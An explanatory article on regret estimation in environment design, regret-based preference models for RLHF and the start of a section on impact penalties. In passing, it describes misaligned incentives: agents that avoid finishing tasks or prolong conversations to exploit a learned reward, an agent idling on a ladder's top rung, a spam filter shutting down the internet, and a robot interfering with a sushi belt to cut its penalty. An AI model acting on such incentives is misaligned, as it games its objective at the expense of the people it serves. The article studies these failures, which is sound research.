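The mouse needs a key to open each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, or 10 keys and 3 chests, it can open at most 3. But chests are scarce in revealing levels, such as the second example, so the mouse is unlikely to open all 3 by chance. If it never does, the highest recorded return stays low and the level appears to offer little room for improvement.

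Suppose the mouse has never opened more than one chest in a revealing level and now opens one on average. Ignoring discounting, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. In an ordinary level it once opened three chests and now opens two on average, so its estimated regret is 1, which is correct. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the revealing one, the opposite of what the designer wants. In the experiments, only this combination of environment and estimate led the adversary to select revealing levels no more often than chance. The problem was worse with ACCEL than with PLR. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage, and its edits would indeed have added more copies of the wrong levels.

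The same estimate works better in the cheese mazes, probably because a single lucky success nearly corrects it. A mouse that happens to reach the cheese after 100 steps earns a return of 0.999^99, or about 0.91. If the shortest path takes 20 steps, the best possible return is about 0.98. The estimate is then only 0.07 too low, and a mouse that keeps running to the corner has a high estimated regret. In Keys and Chests, one lucky chest raises the estimate by only about a third of the possible total.

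This problem does not arise when the designer knows the best score in advance. A multiple-choice question with an answer key has a best score of 1, so a model's regret is its error rate. If a model always answered A, an adversary choosing its questions would select those with other correct answers, if its pool contained any. In most environments the designer has no answer key, and the other common estimates of the best score, such as a second solver's return, have their own biases.

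### Regret that no policy can remove

Even an exact solver does not help if the policy cannot tell which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with an example that combines ordinary mazes with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the policy. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one T-shaped maze and the right arm in the other, and the policy earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one.

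A policy that turns left with probability p has an expected return of 2p − 1 when the goal is on the left, so its regret there is 2(1 − p). When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2p. The worst-case regret is the larger of the two, and it is lowest when p is one half, where both equal 1.

In the ordinary mazes, returns range from 0 to 0.9, so even a policy that never finds the goal has a regret of at most 0.9. The adversary therefore ends up choosing only the T-mazes, each half the time, although the policy has nothing left to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Any policy that guesses evenly in the T-mazes achieves minimax regret, whether it solves all the ordinary mazes or none.

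Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee also becomes too weak to be useful here. When the policy cannot see the level, they increase the permitted shortfall by the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret on the levels the policy meets after training. If it meets only ordinary mazes, and some policy can solve them all perfectly, this increase is 1 − 0 = 1. No policy can earn more than 0.9 in those mazes, so a guarantee of coming within 1 of the best return excludes no policy.

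Beukman and colleagues address this by repeating the game between policy and adversary. After each round, the trainer fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary has chosen so far. The adversary then chooses from the remaining levels, and the policy learns only in situations that the earlier levels could not produce. The rounds continue until the adversary has used every level. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the highest regret among the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this process with a few rounds, such as four.

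"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" compared ReMiDi with PLR and gave both methods the true regret, so estimation errors could not affect the results. In one game, the policy chose among 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The adversary could hide which lever was correct, which also multiplied the rewards and penalties by 10. A policy that guesses on a hidden level has an expected return of about −9.7, while the best possible return is 10. Its regret is therefore about 19.7, and it cannot reduce this. On a visible level, regret is never more than 2. PLR favors levels with high regret, so it trained almost entirely on hidden levels and did badly even on visible ones. ReMiDi solved every visible level, and both methods picked the correct lever about one time in 64 on hidden levels.

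The maze results followed the same pattern. PLR trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and solved fewer ordinary test mazes than ReMiDi. In another experiment, the adversary could blindfold the policy. PLR trained mostly on blindfolded levels, but its policy still solved many of the test mazes.

Beukman and colleagues also trained simulated robots to walk, while the adversary could replace the walking task with one of guessing a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. Average walking returns over 10 runs were much higher with ReMiDi:

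| Robot | PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain irreducible regret, which they note has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that imperfect estimates of regret are less prone to it, but this cannot be true of every estimate. For example, a policy that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so its highest return is 1 and its average is 0. If regret is estimated as the difference between the two, it is still 1. ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of observations each level can produce. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but they expect it to be impractical in many others.

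Another response is to stop using regret to select levels. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses an alternative called learnability, which needs no estimate of the best return. For tasks that end in success or failure, learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. Levels that the policy always or never solves score 0, and those it solves half the time score highest, at 0.25. Learnability would help in the lever game, where guessing on a hidden level scores only about 0.015, but not in the T-mazes, where guessing succeeds half the time and so gets the maximum score.

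Learnability could also miss the levels that matter most for goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate of 0 in a maze where the corner is empty, so that maze would have a learnability score of 0. The mouse's regret there would be close to the maximum, but the trainer would see this only with a good estimate of the best return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied learnability as a defence against wrong goals.

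## How is the best achievable return estimated, and what do the estimates really measure?

Most environments have no exact solver, so researchers estimate the best achievable return from the returns that agents achieve. Some train a second agent and use its return. Others compute a score from the first agent's own attempts, which takes much less computation, but several of these scores measure something other than regret.

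### Using another agent's return

The most direct substitute for a solver is to train a new policy on one level until it stops improving, then subtract the original agent's return from the new policy's. Averaged over fresh episodes, this difference is at most the original agent's true regret. But the method requires a separate training run for every level, and methods such as PLR and ACCEL store thousands of levels and keep replacing them.

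Dennis and colleagues avoid this cost by training their second solver, the antagonist, on all the levels that the adversary makes. Their method is called PAIRED, and it estimates regret as

(highest return of the antagonist over several attempts) − (average return of the agent in training).

Using the antagonist's highest return makes the estimate less noisy, and in an environment without chance that return still cannot exceed the optimum.

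PAIRED's guarantee depends on cooperation between the adversary and the antagonist. If the two together do as well as they can against the agent in training, and the agent also cannot do better against them, then the agent minimises its worst-case regret. Without that cooperation, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, because it could always copy the antagonist's policy. If the antagonist is weak, the agent can meet this guarantee and still perform poorly.

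Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist in two ways. One compared the best agent in a population with the population's average, and the other let whichever of two agents was doing better act as the antagonist. Agents trained with either version solved simpler mazes than agents trained with the original method. The researchers suspect that an antagonist that keeps changing cannot cooperate with the adversary.

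In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues found a type of level on which PAIRED fails. They added a key and a locked door to ordinary mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route, so the agent needs the key. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the other agent, so it probably hasn't learned to use keys either. Both agents then score zero, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary isn't rewarded for making more of these mazes. PAIRED's agents did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. Training them took about 23.5 hours, compared with about 7 for PLR.

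### Scores from the agent's own attempts

PLR and ACCEL need no second agent. They usually rely on the value network, a neural network that many training algorithms already use to predict the return from the current state. Write V̂(s_t) for its prediction at step t of an episode with T steps. One common score, positive value loss, is

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0), where A_t = Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k and δ_k = r_k + γV̂(s_{k+1}) − V̂(s_k).

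δ_k measures how much better a single step went than the network predicted. A_t adds up these differences from step t onwards, giving less weight to later ones (λ is a number between 0 and 1). The score then discards every negative total, so it measures how often and by how much the agent did better than expected.

This formula does not include the best achievable return. A mouse that always runs to an empty corner, and correctly predicts that it will earn nothing, has a positive value loss of zero even though its regret is close to the maximum, while one that plays perfectly but underestimates its return gets a positive score despite having no regret. Mead and colleagues also point out that a mouse tends to do worse than it expects on a hard level, and the score discards these negative surprises.

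The other common score, maximum Monte Carlo, does include an estimate of the optimum:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t [R_max − V̂(s_t)].

R_max is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, the same estimate that failed in Keys and Chests. It takes almost no memory to store but is often too low. In that experiment, the trainer subtracted the agent's measured average return from R_max. The usual formula subtracts the network's predictions instead, which adds a second source of error. If an agent earns 0.9 on a level every time but the network predicts 0.5, the level gets a score of 0.4 even though the agent has mastered it.

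Mead and colleagues note that MaxMC also suits only environments that give their reward at the end of an episode. The formula compares R_max, which covers the whole episode, with V̂(s_t), which covers only what remains. If the agent collects rewards along the way, it has little left to collect near the end, and the formula wrongly counts the resulting gap as regret.

### Do these scores track regret?

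Researchers generally assumed so until Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues tested the assumption in *No Regrets*. Their main environment, JaxNav, simulates a robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot knows the direction of the goal but perceives its surroundings only through a laser range sensor.

Rutherford and colleagues took the best policy that PLR had trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then reran the policy on these levels and compared each level's scores with its success rate. If a level is solvable and the only outcomes are success and failure, regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate rises. MaxMC rose slightly. Positive value loss was somewhat higher on levels the agent solved only some of the time, but it varied so much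 that mastered levels often scored just as high. The researchers suspect that the value network is at fault, because a robot that perceives so little of its surroundings cannot predict its return accurately.

The levels that each method stored during training point the same way:

| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
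| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

So methods meant to find the agent's weaknesses mostly stored levels it could already solve. The comparison with random levels slightly exaggerates the problem, because random levels include impossible ones, which the scores tend to filter out.

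To test whether regret was at fault, Rutherford and colleagues also trained an agent on only solvable levels, with 1 − p as the score. This agent did about as well as their best method. The same score performed poorly when they included unsolvable levels, though they give no figures for this. This score equals regret only if a perfect player would always succeed. On an impossible level, the score is 1 but the true regret is 0, so the trainer keeps choosing levels that teach the agent nothing. The poor result is therefore evidence against assuming that every level is solvable, not against regret.

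### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues instead proposed Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which selects levels by their learnability, p(1 − p). By default, it runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from these 1,000 and the rest are random.

Learnability multiplies the chance that an attempt succeeds by the room left for improvement. The success rate matters because a successful attempt gives the agent something to learn from. On a solvable level, the room for improvement is the regret, so learnability is regret multiplied by the success rate. It estimates how much the agent can gain from practising a level now, but is a poor measure of how far the agent falls short. For example, an agent that solves one level 10% of the time and another 90% of the time has a regret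 of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, but a learnability of 0.09 on both.

Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and then looked at the ones where it did worst. In JaxNav, all the methods had similar averages overall, but SFL did better on its worst levels than the others did on theirs. Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL also improved results, which suggests that the score was the main problem. Even a cruder score, which treated all levels with success rates strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good, beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and a second environment. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

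The extra attempts add little time in a simulator that runs thousands of levels in parallel. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with PLR. The extra attempts would add much more time in a slow simulator.

SFL applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. But if an agent collects 3 of 10 coins every time, its return has zero variance even though it could collect 7 more. Also, if the environment involves chance, even a perfect agent's return varies.

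### Adding the error of a prediction model

In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues keep positive value loss and try to supply what it leaves out. They split the regret from a single action into an error in the estimated optimal value, a difference in immediate reward, and a gap in future value. They argue that positive value loss reflects only the error in the estimated value. Because the gap in future value depends partly on how well a model predicts the environment, they train a model to predict the next observation and use its average error:

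estimated regret = PVL + α × (average prediction error).

Cho and colleagues prove that, if similar states have similar values, a wrong model can distort the expected future value by at most a constant times the model's prediction error. They conclude that adding α times the prediction error to the estimate, with α set to that constant, makes the estimate more accurate in the worst case. This doesn't follow, because the distortion may be far below its upper limit. If the limit is 0.4 and the actual distortion is zero, adding 0.4 makes the estimate worse by 0.4. The added term can also be high just because the environment is unpredictable, and they acknowledge that it becomes noisy in highly random environments.

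The method still worked well in practice. After 10,000 training updates, TRACED solved 66% of attempts on twelve test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL, and took only about 6% longer to train. Part of the gain may come from a separate bonus for levels that seem to help the agent on other levels. Removing the prediction error lowered success from 70% to 40% in one comparison but only to 60% in another, so its contribution is uncertain. Setting the weight α to 100 times its default reduced success to 7%, so a designer has to choose it with some care.

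### Two mazes with the same record

Suppose an agent has failed 100 times in each of two mazes. In the first, a locked door blocks the way to the goal and the agent has never found the key, but the best achievable return is 0.9. In the second, solid walls surround the goal, so the best achievable return is 0. The value network was trained mostly on mazes that the agent can solve, and its predictions reach 0.7 in both mazes.

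| | Key maze | Impossible maze |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.9 | 0 |
| Highest return so far − average return | 0 | 0 |
| Highest predicted value − average return | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Failure rate, 1 − p | 1 | 1 |
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 |

A trainer who uses the highest return so far will ignore the key maze, where the agent has the most to learn. Relying on the optimistic network would lead the trainer to send the agent there, but also to the impossible maze. No score based only on past returns can distinguish the two mazes, because the record for each is 100 zeros. The trainer needs other information, such as a search of the maze's layout.

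### A lower bound on regret

Mead and colleagues start from a quantity that cannot exceed the true regret. Take one episode in a deterministic environment, and let V(s) be the true value of state s under the current policy. Then

V*(s₀) ≥ max over t of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(t−1) r_{t−1} + γ^t V(s_t) ].

This holds because another policy could repeat the episode's first t moves, then follow the current policy, and earn the amount in brackets. The best possible policy earns at least that much, so subtracting V(s₀), the value of the starting position, gives a lower bound on regret.

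For example, suppose an agent averages 0.4 from the start of a maze. In one attempt it reaches a junction worth 0.8 after discounting back to the start, then takes a wrong turn and earns nothing. A policy that always went to that junction first would average 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.4. The trainer can get this lower bound from a failed attempt, which MaxMC cannot do.

The bound requires true values, but in practice the trainer has only the network's predictions. In the impossible maze, every true value is zero. If the network predicts 0.2 at the start and 0.7 further on, the supposed lower bound on regret is 0.5, but the true regret is 0. Taking a maximum makes this worse because it selects the most overestimated state. Chance in the environment can also make the bound invalid, since another policy may be unable to repeat a lucky sequence of moves.

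To limit overestimates, Mead and colleagues look only n steps ahead at a time. For each step t they calculate

G_t^(n) = (highest estimate within the next n steps) − (estimate after n steps),

where each estimate adds the rewards collected since step t to the discounted prediction for the state reached. They average this over different values of n, giving shorter windows more weight, and then over the whole episode. The result, maximised negative advantage (MNA), measures how far the agent slips back from the best positions it reaches. A short window contains fewer states that the network might overrate, but it can miss an improvement that takes longer to reach. Calculating MNA takes only one episode.

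These changes don't solve the problem of impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved. This stops the network from sending the agent to the impossible maze. But it also reduces the key maze's score from 0.7 to 0, so that maze gets no priority until the agent happens to solve it once. The rule discards a level even when a failed attempt has correctly revealed high regret.

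MNA and MaxMC therefore both depend on a first success, but MNA makes better use of it because it needs the success only to show that the level is solvable. MaxMC also uses the return from that success as its estimate of the best achievable return. In these mazes, success earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit used. A first success that takes 80% of the time limit earns 0.28, and MaxMC then treats 0.28 as the best achievable return. If the agent could have finished in 20% of the time limit, the best achievable return is at least 0.82.

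### How the estimates performed

Mead and colleagues trained agents on mazes of 13 by 13 squares and tested them on hand-designed mazes. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to storage locations. The table shows the share of test attempts that the agents solved, averaged over eight training runs.

| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
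| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| PLR with positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| SFL (learnability) | 88% | 68% | 2% |

The choice of estimate made a modest difference in ordinary mazes and a much larger one in key mazes. There, PLR with positive value loss or MaxMC did much worse than training on random levels, and MNA corrected this failure.

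In Sokoban, however, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. A single unreachable box makes a Sokoban level impossible, so most random levels are unsolvable and score zero under both estimates. Many of the remaining levels are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may be better when a large share of the solvable levels are hard, which would make its preference for easier levels an advantage.

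A poor estimate can also do more harm when a program learns to maximise it than when a trainer uses it to pick from random levels. Mead and colleagues built a level generator called DEGen, which fills in a maze square by square as the agent explores it. They rewarded the generator at each step for a high regret estimate, so that it could learn which squares had raised the estimate. When they used MNA as the estimate, the agents succeeded in 96% of attempts in ordinary mazes and 93% in key mazes. When they used positive value loss or MaxMC, the agents did no better than agents trained on random levels, and usually did worse.

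Larger training mazes widened the gap between DEGen and the methods that rely on random levels. All the results below use MNA and the same key-maze tests, so they compare methods of producing levels, not of estimating regret. Agents trained on the two larger maze sizes had half as many training updates.

| Size of training mazes | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
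| 17 by 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 by 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

In a larger maze, a randomly placed door is less likely to block the only route to the goal, so PLR and ACCEL encounter few mazes that require the key. Even with a perfect estimate, they cannot select levels they never encounter. DEGen can learn to build mazes that require the key, but it takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL.

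## What if people's preferences express regret but are read as reward?

In the methods described so far, an algorithm estimates the best achievable return. People who judge an AI system's behaviour may make a similar estimate in their heads. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training AI systems on such judgements, ignores this and treats a choice between two clips as evidence of which clip contained more reward.

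### Two ways to read a choice

People compare clips called segments. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward for each action and uses it to predict which segment a person will pick. If it gives probability P to the segment the person picked, its loss is −log P. It then adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss over all the choices.

To make a prediction, the algorithm needs a preference model, which is a formula that links rewards to choices. The usual one, the partial-return model, compares the reward collected within each segment:

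P(person picks segment 1) = logistic(reward in segment 1 − reward in segment 2),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed comparing how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour:

P(person picks segment 1) = logistic(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1),

where a segment's regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps. If the environment involves no chance, this sum simplifies to

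V*(first state) − [reward collected + V*(last state)].

Suppose a mouse loses 1 point per step until it reaches some cheese five steps away, so V* is −5 at the start. In one segment it takes two steps towards the cheese, and in the other it takes two steps away. It loses 2 points in both, so the partial-return model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. But V* is −3 at the end of the first segment and −7 at the end of the second, so their regrets are 0 and 4, and the regret model gives the first segment a 98% chance.

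The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. A segment in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket contains more reward than one in which they keep their money, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. The models agree if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

### What people's choices reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices made according to the regret model contain enough information to recover the optimal policies. Segments with zero regret rank above all others, and together they show which actions are optimal in every state.

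Choices based on partial return can lack this information. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a bet has equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. With a prize of 9, it would be worth −0.5, and the safe action would be better. Someone who always picks the segment with more reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices don't show which action is better. Adding a constant to every step's reward causes a similar problem, because it doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length but can change which behavior is best. If the mouse gained a point per step instead of losing one, it would do best to avoid the cheese forever.

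Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching online workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The van gains 50 points at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep and loses 1 or 2 for most moves. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices by 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 with the regret model, 0.62 with the partial-return model and 0.69 for a coin toss, which is roughly like giving people's actual choices probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The researchers had deliberately made optimal play hard to work out from most positions, which put the regret model at a disadvantage.

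### Estimating V* while the reward is changing

The researchers could calculate V* for this comparison because they had set the rewards themselves. This is harder for an algorithm that is still learning the rewards, because each adjustment to its estimate may change the best policy, and solving the task again every time would take too long.

Knox and colleagues instead prepared a set of policies in advance. For each policy, they calculated the features it would encounter on average from each state, such as road squares and coins. These averages are called successor features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm can quickly recalculate a policy's value when the weights change. For example, a policy that crosses 10 road squares, passes 2 coins and reaches the destination is worth −10 + 2 + 50 = 42 if each coin is worth 1 point, and 46 if each coin is worth 3.

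The highest value in the set then serves as the estimate of V*. This estimate is never too high, but it is too low if the set contains no optimal policy for the current guess. The algorithm replaces this maximum with an average weighted towards the highest values, which is easier to optimise but lowers the estimate further. It estimates Q* in the same way, so some of the error may cancel when it subtracts one estimate from the other.

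The approximation worked well enough in small grids. The researchers simulated choices that followed each model exactly on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, and learning with the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size. With the human choices, both models always produced near-optimal policies from about 180 choices or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. The researchers had collected some of the human choices specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

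### Using the optimal advantage as a reward

Most RLHF systems use the partial-return model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a system learns if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both assign a number to each step and compare the totals. The number is the reward in the partial-return model and the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, in the regret model. An algorithm that fits these numbers to regret-based choices therefore learns the optimal advantage, even though its designer thinks it is learning the reward.

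If the algorithm learns the optimal advantage without error, this confusion doesn't change which policies are optimal. Optimal advantages are never above zero, so the highest possible total is 0. A system can only achieve that total by taking a best action every time. Training can be faster, because each action's advantage immediately shows whether it was a mistake. But the extra training is unnecessary, since the system could just take the action with the highest learned advantage.

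Errors matter because people's choices don't determine the overall level of the numbers. In the cheese example, a step towards the cheese has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2. Adding 1.5 to both gives 1.5 and −0.5, which fits people's choices between equally long segments just as well. A mouse that treats these numbers as rewards gains 1 point every time it steps towards the cheese and back, so without discounting it does best by never reaching the cheese. A mouse that always takes the action with the highest number still goes straight to the cheese.

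Knox and colleagues predicted that the outcome would depend on loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total reward, the system will avoid finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it should keep going. They tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids. In only 75 runs did treating the learned advantage as a reward perform differently from simply taking the highest-rated action. In 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted from the loops which method would do better. The confusion was therefore usually harmless in these grids. But they could not explain what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer would not know in advance whether the system will avoid finishing or rush to finish.

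They also tested two remedies:

- *Shifting the numbers.* Subtracting the highest number in each state from all the numbers in that state sets the best action to 0. This removed the difference between the two methods in all 90 grids. The researchers advise against it because it could change the optimal policies if people had judged by partial return after all.
- *Continuing past the end.* Segments can run on after the task has finished, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. Adding a constant to the earlier steps then changes the comparison between a segment that finishes early and one that doesn't, so people's choices help to fix the level. This brought the highest numbers closer to 0 and greatly improved the resulting policies, but some bias towards or away from finishing often remained.

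### A different reading of language-model training

The developers of ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 used the partial-return model to fine-tune language models. They treated each response as a single action and trained the language model to maximise that response's score, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which Knox and colleagues consider unjustified for a system that holds conversations.

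They point out that the regret model makes this assumption unnecessary. If people judge by regret, a response's score is its optimal advantage, which already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring response is then correct whatever the discount factor. The developers don't need to change their code, only how they interpret it.

This could explain why the method works so well, but it isn't evidence that annotators think about later turns. The interpretation would also matter in practice if developers began summing scores over whole conversations. The arbitrary constant would then affect training, and a model whose responses usually scored above zero could gain by prolonging the conversation.

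### When the learned reward is V* itself

The optimal advantage is fairly safe to use as a reward because it subtracts the value of the state in which the system took the action. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can happen without this subtraction.

The example has three states, which we can think of as a lobby, a doorway and a prize. The system earns 0 in the lobby, −1 in the doorway and, say, 20 at the prize, after which it returns to the lobby. Each attempt to leave the lobby has a 1 in 15 chance of succeeding. The best policy always moves on and earns about 1.1 per step on average. Staying in the doorway earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

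Now suppose people compare two moves from the same state and consider the future value of the states those moves lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the algorithm assigns a reward to each state and interprets the choices as partial return, it learns V* plus a constant. If the lobby's learned reward is set to 0, the doorway's is 16.8 and the prize's is 18.9. The system can't stay at the prize, so it earns the most by standing in the doorway forever. The optimal advantage would have discouraged this, because staying in the doorway has an advantage of −2.1 per step.

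If the prize is large enough and the wait in the lobby long enough, mixing even a little value into the reward has the same effect. Training then favours the worst policy. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to fetch a key, but the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung.

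### Learning a policy without computing V*

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to use the regret model without estimating V*, Q* or a reward. They work in a version of reinforcement learning that gives a policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage has a simple relationship to the optimal policy:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s),

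where α sets the size of the bonus. The algorithm can therefore replace the advantages in the regret model with the log-probabilities of the policy it is training. It then adjusts the policy directly to make people's choices more probable.

This also removes the arbitrary constant. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add to one, so the algorithm cannot add 1.5 to every advantage. With limited data, however, many policies can fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by favouring policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

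They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, it beat an earlier method, which learns a reward first, on five of the six tasks. On image data it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, with less than a quarter of the parameters. But the simulated choices followed the regret model, so these tests don't show how well the method handles real people's judgements. Results with human choices on four walking and hopping datasets were mixed. The method scored 109 against the earlier method's 89 on one dataset, and 48 against 72 on another.

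Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to fine-tune language models, is a special case of this method in which each segment is a single response to the same prompt. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to responses with several steps. They define regret as V* minus the Q-value under the policy that wrote the rest of the response. They add a term to the DPO formula for how far that policy departs from the optimal one, and estimate this term from the recorded text.

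With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method won 55% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of response quality, after adjusting for length. DPO won 33%, and KTO, which is based on a different theory of human judgement, won 52%. KTO did better than their method on several other tests. The training data were synthetic, and the mathematics data ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The results therefore show that the method trains models well, but they don't show that people judge by regret.

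### Which "best" do people have in mind?

The regret model assumes that people compare a system's behaviour with optimal behaviour, but they may expect less of the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. If training on that choice produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge. In a human study, the researchers changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities. Their simulations also showed that it is often better for annotators not to assume optimal behaviour.

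*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) avoids the need to estimate the best achievable outcome. It assumes that people judge a segment by adding its reward to a rough forecast of how well the current policy will do afterward, so annotators need to predict only the system they are watching. The method beat three alternatives in most tests on simulated robots and language models, with a larger lead on longer tasks.

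A designer can also try to make people's answers fit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the delivery game. They steered people towards one of the two models and compared them with a control group.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
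|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

Showing the numbers isn't practical in real training because it requires knowing the true reward. Changing the question is much easier. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

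Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game the control group's answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial-return model.

In most cases, steering people towards a model also helped the algorithm learn better rewards. The exception was the group that learned to calculate partial returns and then judged segments from the same game. Their answers followed the model more closely than the control group's, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them. The researchers say this is because choices based on partial return leave out information.

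## Which counterfactual should an impact penalty compare with?

Impact penalties use a counterfactual as their reference value. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed such penalties as an alternative to listing everything a powerful system must not do. A spam-filtering system could meet its goal by shutting down the internet, and a designer can't foresee every such shortcut. A penalty on large changes of any kind would discourage this one even if the designer hadn't listed it.

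Most versions share one form. At each step the system receives

r(s, a) − β × d(new state; impact baseline),

where r is the task reward, d measures the deviation from the impact baseline and β sets the penalty's weight. If a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, β should be high enough that saving a few steps isn't worth breaking the vase. It should also be low enough that a robot making an omelette still breaks eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that the impact baseline and the deviation measure can each create bad incentives of their own.

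### Three impact baselines and what they wrongly reward

The simplest impact baseline is the state in which the system started. A designer can record it, so it requires no prediction. But the penalty also counts changes that the system didn't cause, like the child breaking the vase in the earlier example. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so a robot that happens to be crossing the room can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, a behavior called interference.

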